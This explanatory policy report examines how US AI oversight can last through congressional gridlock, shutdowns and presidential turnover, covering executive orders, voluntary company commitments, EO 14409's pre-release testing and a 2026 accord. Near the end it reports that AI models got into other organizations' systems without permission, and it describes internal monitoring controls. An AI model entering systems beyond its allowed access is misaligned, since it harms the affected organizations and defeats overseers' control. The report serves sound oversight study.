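# Designing AI oversight that survives legislative gridlock and government dysfunction

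## What AI oversight without a new law is, and the ways it breaks down

AI oversight means holding the companies that build and sell artificial intelligence to some standard of safety and honesty, and making sure there are consequences when they fall short. In many industries, a legislature starts by passing a law that sets out companies' duties and names the agency that enforces them. The United States has no such law for AI in general, so anyone who wants AI oversight in December 2026 has to build it from older laws, presidential orders, purchasing rules, state laws, technical standards, lawsuits and private contracts.

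AI oversight involves four jobs. Someone has to set requirements, for example that a developer test a new model for its ability to help with a cyberattack before releasing it. Someone has to find out what developers actually do, through reports, subpoenas, incident notices or employees who speak up. Someone has to check that information, because a company's account of its own testing may be unreliable, and a requirement that nobody checks is voluntary in practice. And someone has to penalize failure, which might mean a fine, a lost contract, damages in court or a cancelled insurance policy. Different bodies can do these jobs. For example, a state legislature can set a requirement that a private auditor checks and a jury enforces.

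### The legal instruments

In the United States, eight kinds of instrument provide most AI oversight that doesn't require a new law. They differ in who can create them and who can end them. The second difference matters more for durability, which is how likely a mechanism is to keep working through a deadlocked legislature, a weakened agency and a change of administration.

| Instrument | What it is | Who creates it | Who can end it |
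|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A law passed by a legislature | Congress with the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers without it; a state legislature and governor | A later legislature; a court that finds it unconstitutional; for a state law, also Congress |
| Delegated power | Authority that an existing statute gives to an agency | Congress or a state legislature | The legislature, by amending the statute; courts, by reading it narrowly |
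| Rule | A binding regulation, usually made after public consultation | An agency that holds delegated power | The agency, generally by a similar process; a court; Congress |
| Guidance | An office's statement of how it reads the law or what it expects | An agency or a White House office | The same office, usually with a new memo |
| Executive order | The president's written instruction to the executive branch | The president | The same or a later president, at once; a court; Congress |
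| Contract term | A condition of a sale | The buyer and the seller | Both parties by agreement; the contract's expiry; often the government alone, by cancelling |
| Voluntary standard | A technical specification that companies choose to follow | A standards body, public or private | The body, by withdrawing it; any company, by ignoring it |
| Tort claim | A lawsuit for compensation over harm | The injured person, mostly under state law | A court; a settlement; a legislature that narrows liability |

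Agencies can oversee AI with power that Congress has already delegated to them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can pursue a company that lies about its chatbot without waiting for a chatbot law. WSGR Data Advisor's *What's Happening at the FTC During the Government Shutdown* (2025) lists deceptive AI claims and the effects of chatbots on children among the agency's concerns that year. President Trump made a similar point about existing power while arguing against new legislation, in a post quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026): "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!"

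A July 2025 inventory by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, gives a rough idea of how long these instruments last. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 94 government-wide AI requirements, drawn from five statutes, six executive orders and three guidance documents. GAO counted only duties on federal agencies, so they affect a private developer mainly when it sells to the government. The statutes from 2020 had survived two changes of administration. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs agency budgets and management, issued two AI memos in March and September 2024 and replaced both in April 2025. Executive orders fell in between. Two that Trump signed in his first term were still on the list after President Biden's four years in office, since an order stays in force unless a later president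 chooses to revoke it.

A statute can also stay in force while its substance changes. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue guidance to agencies on AI and names the topics, but it leaves much of the content to whoever runs OMB.

### Five breakdowns that go by the name of gridlock

The most familiar failure is that no new law passes. In September 2026, several bipartisan AI safety bills were before Congress, but none had enough support to advance, even after AI companies themselves had warned of national security risks. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay the recess until members passed safeguards.

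An agency can also lose the means to use its powers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes much of the government's technical guidance on AI, lost more than 700 positions in about a year. Its Information Technology Laboratory lost about 89 people and had 289 left, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The laboratory validates the encryption products that federal agencies buy. It had cut its backlog from nearly two years to about six months, but the program's manager said it did so despite the departures. A commission also needs a quorum, a minimum number of members, before it can vote, and a president can leave it without one by removing commissioners.

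A new administration can reverse its predecessor's policy, as Trump did in January 2025 when he rescinded Executive Order 14110, Biden's main order on AI. The agencies may still have all the staff they need, but their instructions have changed.

Officials can also turn a working oversight tool against companies they dislike. The nearest federal AI example is Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the models agencies buy to prioritize truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order applies to every vendor, and its existence doesn't prove abuse. But officials have to decide which answers are neutral, and one of them could use that judgment to shut out a particular company, a problem that more staff and money would make worse.

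Finally, a higher level of government can block a lower one. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal framework that would preempt, or displace, state laws on AI development for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Congress has not enacted it, but if it did, even state legislatures that work well would lose part of their authority.

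Treating these breakdowns as one problem leads to bad design, because protecting against one can increase exposure to another. A state law stays in effect when federal funding lapses, but Congress can preempt it. Wide discretion lets a small agency act quickly but also lets a hostile official act selectively.

### What Congress has passed

Congress still passes laws. Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). Congress has also passed some AI measures. Members have introduced hundreds of bills that use the term since 2017, and fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nearly half of the enacted measures were provisions inside spending or defense bills, and none gave an agency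 broad authority over how companies develop or use AI.

Most federal AI statutes organize the government's own dealings with AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 set up a White House office, a coordinating committee and an advisory committee. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 directed science agencies to support AI research and technical standards. The Advancing American AI Act, also of 2022, made most agencies keep an inventory of their AI uses and told OMB to ensure that contracts for AI address privacy and civil rights. These statutes are useful, and some of the oversight mechanisms available today depend on them. But they don't require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report anything about models they haven't sold to the government.

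Later additions have been narrow. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. Mintz's *President Trump Signs AI Deepfake Act into Law* (2025) called it the first US law to substantially regulate a type of AI-generated content. In December 2025 the annual defense authorization act directed intelligence agencies to track the safety, efficacy and fairness of their AI models, and to apply similar tests to public models they use. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* described the act's guardrails as very limited. The following month the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, on AI-enabled sexual exploitation, and sent it to the House, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Congress seems able to agree on AI when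 the harm is concrete and the victim is easy to picture.

Together, the broader bills of 2026 would have covered all four jobs of oversight. The Obernolte-Trahan bill would make large frontier developers publish frameworks that address catastrophic risk, which sets a requirement and makes information public. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted a "kill switch" in powerful models and authority for the Department of Homeland Security to order shutdowns. Roll Call identified several obstacles. Trump called the issue a "hoax", Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves, and Senate leaders doubted they had time for a vote. Preemption put off some safety advocates and Democrats who might otherwise have backed the Obernolte-Trahan bill.

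### What the midterms change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, and take control in January. The newsletter Washington Policy Review (2026), in *So, About That Election*, reported that they had won at least 54 Senate seats, with two races uncalled, and 254 House seats, with 19 uncalled. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a frontier AI law stronger than the Obernolte-Trahan bill to pass in the first months of 2027, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption. Hashim notes that with 56 senators, Democrats would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that end debate on most Senate bills.

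The president is a harder obstacle. Trump keeps the veto, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, and overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. If Democrats won every uncalled race, they would have 56 and 273. So a law needs either Trump's signature or many Republican defections. Hashim thinks Trump is now more likely to sign, because the defeat may discredit the advisers who opposed regulation and because AI companies are softening their own opposition. That may be right, but it is a forecast, made the morning after an election, that Trump will change his mind, and anyone designing oversight now would be unwise to depend on it.

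Some consequences of the Democratic midterm wins don't need the president's agreement. Bracy (2026) noted in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that committee control brings subpoena power. Committees can use subpoenas to find out what developers do. Franzen (2026) added leverage over spending and the ability to block nominees in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Using either of these two powers can also weaken oversight. Blocking a nominee leaves a seat empty on a commission that may need a quorum, and a spending fight that goes on too long closes the agencies.

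### What a shutdown stops

Congress funds most agencies through twelve annual spending bills. When the money runs out and no temporary extension is in place, the Antideficiency Act forbids agencies to take on new financial obligations, with a few exceptions. The FTC's *Shutdown of Federal Trade Commission Operations* (2025), the agency's plan for such a lapse, lists them: work with another source of funding, work that prevents an imminent threat to life or property, work that the law expressly authorizes to continue, and work necessary for any of these or for an orderly closure. Employees who do none of this work are furloughed, or put on unpaid leave. Companies must still obey the law while the staff who enforce it are on furlough.

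The last long shutdown to reach both NIST and the FTC began on October 1, 2025. It was still running on November 7, by which time it had passed the previous record of 35 days. The plans for it look like this:

| Agency or bureau | Staff before | Most staff kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 3,426 | 1,183 | 34.5% |
| FTC, whole agency | 1,183 | 402 | 34% |
| FTC, Bureau of Consumer Protection | 410 | 77 | 19% |
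| FTC, Bureau of Competition | 373 | 187 | 50% |

The NIST figures come from the Commerce Department's plan, which Friedman (2025) reported in *Shutdown plans*. The number 1,183 appears twice by coincidence. These are planned numbers, but the FTC's were close to what happened. Broadband Breakfast's *Shutdown Stalls Tech and Telecom Oversight Across Washington* reported that about 400 FTC employees were at work.

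The FTC's shutdown plan keeps staff for merger reviews because they have statutory deadlines. Consumer protection investigations, the kind most likely to concern an AI product, mostly have no such deadlines, and the plan suspends them unless a time limit on the case is about to expire or consumers are losing substantial amounts of money. The FTC also stops making rules, closes its complaint lines and pauses cases before its own judges. In federal court, its lawyers ask for delays and continue only if a judge refuses or the harm is urgent. A company that must give the FTC documents gets an extra day for each day of the shutdown, unless the commission orders otherwise.

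Programs with money from outside the annual spending bills can continue during a shutdown. Most NIST research was due to stop, but the Commerce Department's plan let NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation continue any activities that had other funding, according to Axios' *What the government shutdown means for tech* (2025). Zhang (2025) explained in *Federal Science on Pause Amid Shutdown* that semiconductor research could continue with money from the CHIPS and Science Act. The patent office, which is funded by fees, expected to stay open. But funding does not guarantee staff, and many of the AI center's employees had lost their jobs earlier that year.

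A pause can also turn into a permanent loss. Before the 2025 shutdown, OMB (2025) told agencies that programs without funding were "no longer statutorily required to be carried out" and directed them to consider layoffs. That reading is contestable because a lapse in funding does not repeal the statute behind a program. Two public-sector unions sued over the threatened layoffs. By mid-October, OMB had reported in a filing that layoffs at the Commerce Department numbered about 600, though a department official told reporters the number was nearer 440. Fewer than 40 were at NIST, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), and a judge had temporarily blocked the firings.

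Two more funding lapses followed in 2026. One ended on February 3, and the other closed only the Department of Homeland Security, from February 14 to April 30. Current funding expires on December 11. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that lawmakers expected another stopgap, probably into February or March. The new Congress would then face its first funding deadline within weeks of taking office, in the same months that Hashim expects it to pass an AI law.

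## How to test whether an oversight mechanism will last

Policy analysts can spend so much effort on whether a proposal will pass that they forget to ask whether it will last, as Patashnik and Weaver (2020) warn in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*. Their remedy is a checklist of risk factors and warning signs, which they tried out on the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. AI oversight needs a checklist of its own, because many of the available mechanisms never go through a vote in Congress and they can break down in several different ways. Anyone who has a mechanism's legal text and its budget can answer most of these six questions:

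| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who can end it? | Several independent actors, and only if they agree | One official |
| How quickly? | After a public process that takes months and leaves time to sue | The same day, by signature or memo |
| Who would lose if it ended, and would they fight back? | Organized groups with money at stake | The general public, with each person losing a little |
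| Who pays for it? | Several sources, or one that needs no yearly vote | One annual appropriation |
| Who can enforce it without the federal executive? | A state attorney general, a private plaintiff, a customer or an insurer | Nobody |
| What does a shutdown do to it? | Nothing, or a short delay | It stops, and companies' obligations lapse in the meantime |

The answers affect one another. An order that one signature can end may still last for decades if nobody gains much by ending it.

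### Who can end it, and how quickly

Government agencies appear to end more often than political scientists used to think. In 1976, Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) objected that Kaufman had compared the agencies of 1923 with those of 1973, and so had missed every agency that was created and ended between those years.

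Lewis used the government's directory to list 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory bodies. By the end of 1997, 251 of them were gone. Lewis's article gives this share as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, which *Bureaucratic Deaths* in The Wilson Quarterly also reports.

Lewis used a Cox model to estimate how an agency's risk of ending in a given year, if it had lasted that long, was related to its circumstances. The risk was about 67% higher when the sitting president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It was about twice as high under unified government, when one party holds both Congress and the White House, as under divided government. Agencies that Congress created by statute had about half the risk of those the executive branch created.

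Halving the risk helps, but it still leaves an agency far from safe. An agency's work also tends to continue after the agency is abolished. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. So someone designing an AI testing program should consider first whether a law requires the testing, and then which office does it. The choice of office still matters, because Lewis notes that reorganizations usually bring a change of policy.

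Executive orders are easier to end than agencies, but presidents leave most of them in place. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, Thrower (2017) used survival analysis to study the revocation of executive orders between 1937 and 2013. According to Knowt's study notes on the article, *Thrower 2017 AJPS*, presidents had revoked 25% of the orders. The notes also give a 20% lower risk of revocation for orders issued under divided government, which tend to be more moderate, and a 30% lower risk for orders based on a recent statute.

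Those percentages are less reliable than they look. In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky rebuilt the dataset and found 20 missing revocations and 65 orders whose revocation had been attributed to the wrong president. A single order that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 accounted for about 23% of all the revocations, and the White House said at the time that the revoked orders were obsolete or inactive. Lowande and Poznansky could also make the main effects positive, negative or insignificant by changing the control variables. The most robust result was that presidents revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with.

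Their own regression covers orders issued up to 2020 and asks whether the president in the following term revoked each one. Its coefficients imply these revocation rates for orders that a president issued under unified government and whose results a successor could easily undo:

| Next president | Under unified government | Under divided government |
|---|---|---|
| Same party | 8% | 15% |
| Opposing party | 28% | 19% |

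Orders were most at risk under an opposing president with a friendly Congress, as agencies were in Lewis's study. For orders with results that are hard to undo, such as a transfer of land, the rates under unified government were only 3% and 14%, although the second estimate is imprecise. By this reasoning, an AI order is safer once agencies have built a testing laboratory or published their findings than while it exists only as instructions.

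These are averages over eighty years, and they include many routine orders that no successor would bother to revoke. Orders have fared worse in recent changes of administration. *Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript on the same subject, reports that George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's. On his first day in office in 2025, Trump overturned 78 of Biden's orders, according to a New York Times count cited in a student review at Bowdoin College. Presidents also change orders without revoking them. According to the manuscript, they later altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 in some way, and amended 21%.

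An official without the legal power to end a mechanism may still be able to disable it by removing its staff. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team under Elon Musk, tried to effectively eliminate several small agencies. According to Wake Up To Politics' *DOGE's Final Failure*, it put almost all the staff of AmeriCorps, which runs community service programs, on leave and ordered an end to almost half of the agency's grants. It therefore helps to ask who can put a mechanism's staff on leave, as well as who can legally end it.

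### Who would lose, and would they fight back

AI oversight is the kind of reform that is hard to keep. It mainly benefits the general public, whose members each gain a little and seldom organize, while the companies it restrains have the money and motive to resist. *Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) examines what happened to such reforms after they passed, in six areas: taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation, emissions trading, welfare and government purchasing. Patashnik argues that the reforms that last break up the old arrangement of agencies and interest groups around a policy, which changes the politics that follow. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) draws the same lesson from the book, that a reform lasts best if it changes institutions or the way policy is made.

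Airline deregulation is the easiest case to picture. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled fares and routes, closed in 1985. After that, airlines that wanted the old protection back had no regulator to lobby. We can't tell from six case studies how often reforms survive, and another author might have picked different ones, but designers can still use the explanation they provide.

Applied to AI, the explanation suggests building up groups that would lose money if oversight ended, even if they don't care about AI safety for its own sake. A developer that has paid for a testing team may want its competitors to bear the same cost. Auditors would want to keep their fees, and a hospital that buys AI tools might not want to go back to checking them itself.

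But such groups form only if people expect the rule to stay. Maltzman and Shipan, summarizing their research on how long laws last, point out that rational actors won't invest in complying with a law they expect to disappear. A requirement that looks temporary may never gain the defenders who could have made it permanent. This is a reason to be wary of announcing an AI rule as a stopgap, even when it is one.

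Patashnik and Zelizer describe how beneficiaries protected Medicare, the health program for older Americans, as President Johnson had been confident they would. But the program didn't lead to coverage for other groups, which some of its sponsors had hoped for. Policies can also create opponents. In *Limiting Policy Backlash*, Patashnik warns that they sometimes provoke the backlash that threatens them.

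Oversight bodies are especially exposed to this because a good one publishes things that powerful people dislike. Lewis describes how the Bureau of Agricultural Economics angered members of Congress with its cotton price forecasts and Southern conservatives with a community survey in Mississippi. The Eisenhower administration abolished it. An AI evaluator that reports a dangerous flaw in a popular product could expect similar trouble, so it needs political allies before it publishes its first unwelcome report.

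### Money, enforcement and shutdowns

Funding is safest when nobody has to vote for it each year. Stuart Kasdin's research, which the Niskanen Center featured on its podcast, found that programs are more likely to survive if they run through the tax code or as entitlements, meaning benefits that the government must pay to everyone who qualifies. AI oversight can't easily take either form, and its nearest equivalents are fees and contracts. But fees from the companies under review give those companies some influence over the reviewer.

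A mechanism with secure funding can still fail if the only body allowed to enforce it answers to the president. One test is therefore whether someone outside the federal executive has both a legal right to act and a reason to use it. Executive orders do badly on this test. *Between Two Fires* explains that outsiders find it difficult to establish standing, the right to sue, over an order, and that courts can't review one under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. If a president ignores a predecessor's AI order without revoking it, a private citizen can do little about it. Even a right to sue is of little use if only the developer can get at the evidence of harm.

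One test is whether the mechanism still works when a deadline passes during a government shutdown. If a rule lets a developer release a model unless an agency objects within 30 days, a 35-day shutdown would let the developer release it without review. If the rule instead made the developer wait for the agency's answer, the shutdown would block the release, which would protect the public but give every developer a reason to oppose the rule. Arranging in advance for a private auditor to finish the review on the agency's behalf avoids both problems.

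Moving oversight to the states makes it less vulnerable to federal shutdowns, but it can still be exposed to state budget trouble. Divided government makes late state budgets more likely, and some of those delays lead to shutdowns, according to Patricia Kirkland's research, discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Are Divided Governments the Cause of Delays and Shutdowns*. Some states miss their budget deadlines year after year, while others usually meet them because the consequences of being late are so severe.

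### Comparing a mechanism with a real statute

Laws decay too, so being less solid than a law is not enough reason to reject these mechanisms. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied how soon Congress amended significant laws after passing them, and found that laws from diverse coalitions were less durable than laws from strong, unified ones. According to their project summary, laws also last longer when the House and Senate are ideologically close and when the law itself is simpler and less divisive.

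Maltzman and Shipan's findings suggest that a federal AI law passed in 2027 would be especially likely to be amended early. The subject is complicated, and a Democratic Congress would need a Republican president to sign the law or enough votes to override his veto.

*The roots of legislative durability* (Whyman, 2016) traces how long all 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012 lasted, and finds that the most durable ones came out of lengthy deliberation. They had usually gone through several committees and come to a vote before the final rush of a session. Whyman argues that law lasts when lawmakers with different sources of information compromise, which is nearly the opposite of Maltzman and Shipan's conclusion.

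Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counts. Maltzman and Shipan treat any significant amendment as the end of the original bargain, even if it strengthens the law, whereas Whyman follows individual provisions. A compromise could easily be amended and still keep most of its text. For AI oversight, survival of the main duties matters more than an untouched text, so Whyman's measure seems more useful.

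Whyman also found that durable laws tend to leave out provisions unrelated to their subject. This suggests that the many AI measures Congress has added to defense and spending bills are less likely to last.

Underfunding or changes in guidance like OMB's can also weaken a statute without amending it. The fair comparison for any mechanism is a statute Congress could plausibly pass, with the staff and money it would actually get.

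### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that an executive order on AI has a 5% chance of being revoked in an ordinary year and a 60% chance in a year when the presidency changes party. Its chance of surviving eight years with one such change is 0.95^7 × 0.4, or about 28%.

Changing one assumption at a time shows where the danger lies:

| Assumption | Chance of surviving eight years |
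|---|---|
| Original numbers | 28% |
| Ordinary-year risk of 1% instead of 5% | 37% |
| Turnover-year risk of 30% instead of 60% | 49% |
| No change of party | 66% |
| Two changes of party | 12% |

Most of the risk comes in the year when power changes hands, so effort is best spent on helping the mechanism survive that year. For example, a president's staff could make sure companies and agencies act on an order before the next inauguration.

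The 5% is close to the rate of about 4% a year that Lewis found for agencies (251 endings over 6,550 agency-years). The 60% is much higher than the historical average for orders. Even the worst combination in Lowande and Poznansky's data gave 28% over a whole term, and using that figure for the turnover year would raise the order's chance of survival to about 50%. But the average order is not contested, and Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office. The calculation also assumes that each year's risk is independent, but an order that has already survived one hostile president is probably safer than this assumption implies.

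Now suppose a statute has a 3% chance of repeal or serious damage in an ordinary year and a 10% chance in a turnover year. It would have about a 73% chance of surviving the same eight years. But if Congress has only a one-in-three chance of passing it, the chance of having a working statute at the end is about 24%, slightly worse than the order's 28%. These numbers are invented too, and a different guess about Congress would reverse the ranking, but being available today should still count in a mechanism's favor.

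### When a mechanism lasts too long

An oversight mechanism that nobody can end may also be impossible to fix. *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (Merrill, 2018) describes this problem in some of the most important American laws, including the Administrative Procedure Act and the Sherman Antitrust Act. Polarization has made these laws very hard to amend, so the people who interpret them have to decide what to do when legislators can't update the text.

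Rigid rules can also fail to last. LSE's *Enshrining policy in a state's constitution means that it is more likely to be rewritten* found that state constitutions full of detailed policy are more likely to be replaced as the parties' share of seats shifts. The locked-in details gave later politicians a reason to replace the whole document.

The insulation that protects an agency from bad presidents also keeps good ones from directing it. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) worries that if the agencies that persist are also the ones most immune to presidential direction, presidents will lose the ability to manage the executive branch over time. An AI regulator that a hostile White House can't control is attractive, but if it becomes lazy, too close to the industry or wrong, no elected official can easily correct it.

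AI makes the problem worse because what needs checking changes so fast. A law that required developers to run one named test would become useless as soon as every model passed it, and might take years to amend. It is safer to make the duty hard to remove while allowing regular changes to the details. For example, a statute or contract could require developers to test each new model for dangerous abilities and publish the results, while a technical body updates the list of tests every year.

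The other common way to force a correction is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. *Lasting Legislation*, a law article on temporary tax provisions, considers the recent arguments for such clauses and still favors permanent laws. With Congress deadlocked, the case against sunset clauses is stronger, since a good rule could expire simply because nobody managed to hold a vote.

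A scheduled review can give the same second look without that danger, if the old rule stays in force until someone adopts a new one. The review needs a date, a named reviewer, and someone with the power to act on the findings. It also needs protection against an official who would use it to gut the rule, such as a requirement to publish the evidence for any change and let outside experts respond before the change takes effect.

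## Using presidential orders and voluntary company commitments

Presidential orders and company promises are the fastest tools for overseeing AI. Biden and Trump each tried both between July 2023 and December 2026, which gives a short record of how well these tools work and what remains of them after a change of president.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden White House persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, to make eight commitments about their most powerful models. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments were meant to last until regulations on the same issues took effect, so they did not expire with Biden's term.

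The White House created no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from outside. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

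The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The averages for each commitment show more about what companies were willing to do:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities and limits | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Red-team models (attack them to find dangerous behavior) | 35% |
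| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights (the files that make up a trained model) | 23% |

The score for labeling is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The study's abstract gives 17% for protecting model weights instead of 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets full marks in the score table but is listed elsewhere among the companies that scored zero.

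A zero may only mean that a company didn't disclose what it did. Most of the commitments didn't require it to publish anything, and it has good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. A high score doesn't prove that signing changed anything, either. The first seven signers averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing practices already fit the commitments better. The study is therefore stronger evidence about accountability than about behavior. More than a year after most of the companies signed, outsiders could find no proof for nearly half of what they had promised.

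Companies made a second round of promises after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve then published frameworks describing how they would manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores can't be compared directly with those measuring how well companies kept their own promises, because this test was much harder.

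The wording of the frameworks matters more for durability. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big decisions such as pausing development, and some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) partly blames competition, because once one lab lowers its standards, the others have a reason to follow.

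### What outlived Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, classifies the order as applying mainly to government. The main exception required developers of the most powerful models, under the Defense Production Act of 1950, to report their training plans and safety test results to the Commerce Department. The department proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024 but didn't finish it before Biden left office.

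Trump's order revoking it, published in the Federal Register (2025), promises to "restore common sense to the Federal Government" and then lists the orders it ends. But the results of Biden's order didn't all disappear with it:

| What the order created or expanded | What happened after January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chief AI officers at federal agencies | Survived: GAO still listed them as a requirement in July 2025 |
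| Yearly inventories of agencies' AI uses | Survived: a 2022 statute and an order from Trump's first term also supported them |
| White House memos on using and buying AI | Rewritten in April 2025 |
| The AI Safety Institute at NIST | Kept, with a new name and mission, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Developers' duty to report to the Commerce Department | Ended, with the rule unfinished |

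The parts that survived either had another legal basis or were useful to the new administration. Trump also wanted agencies to adopt AI, and a chief AI officer can help with that. The reporting duty, which mattered most for overseeing developers, had neither advantage. It also had not been made into a final rule, which would have been harder to remove.

Wang and colleagues point out that nobody revoked the 2023 company commitments. But no one was assigned to collect evidence of compliance, so the companies could let the commitments lapse without announcing it.

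### Executive Order 14409, step by step

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the Trump White House was considering a group to oversee the testing of powerful models before release. In a statement, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, linked the move to Mythos, an Anthropic model that it said could have "wreaked havoc on the internet" (Hardin, *White House working group on AI*, 2026). Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The law firm Ropes & Gray called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

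According to the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process works like this:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
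2. The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the definition.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

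A developer can decline to take part. The order rules out using its testing provisions to create a mandatory license or approval for new models. It also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, and it depends on available funding. The order doesn't require a developer to delay releasing a model that testers find dangerous.

The 30-day limit seems to have been a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

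The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers decline to participate, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered if it were mediocre at hacking.

Another weakness is that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes using existing government-funded research centers as independent assessors and having NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

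Calling the arrangement "voluntary" may also be misleading. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company deciding whether to share its next model may cooperate to avoid the same treatment. Compliance could be high for now as a result, but the pressure comes from current officials and could disappear when they leave.

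On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary framework but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials planned to discuss it with companies the next day. On September 10, CBS News reported that the White House still hadn't published it. Without the text, outsiders can't tell what a participating company has agreed to do and wouldn't notice if the terms changed.

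### The September 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both joined the 2023 commitments, were not among the signers. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text, which describes four layers of oversight inside each company:

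- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The controls must also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. That wording came after Anthropic reported four cases of its models getting into other organizations' systems without permission, and after OpenAI and Meta disclosed testing incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

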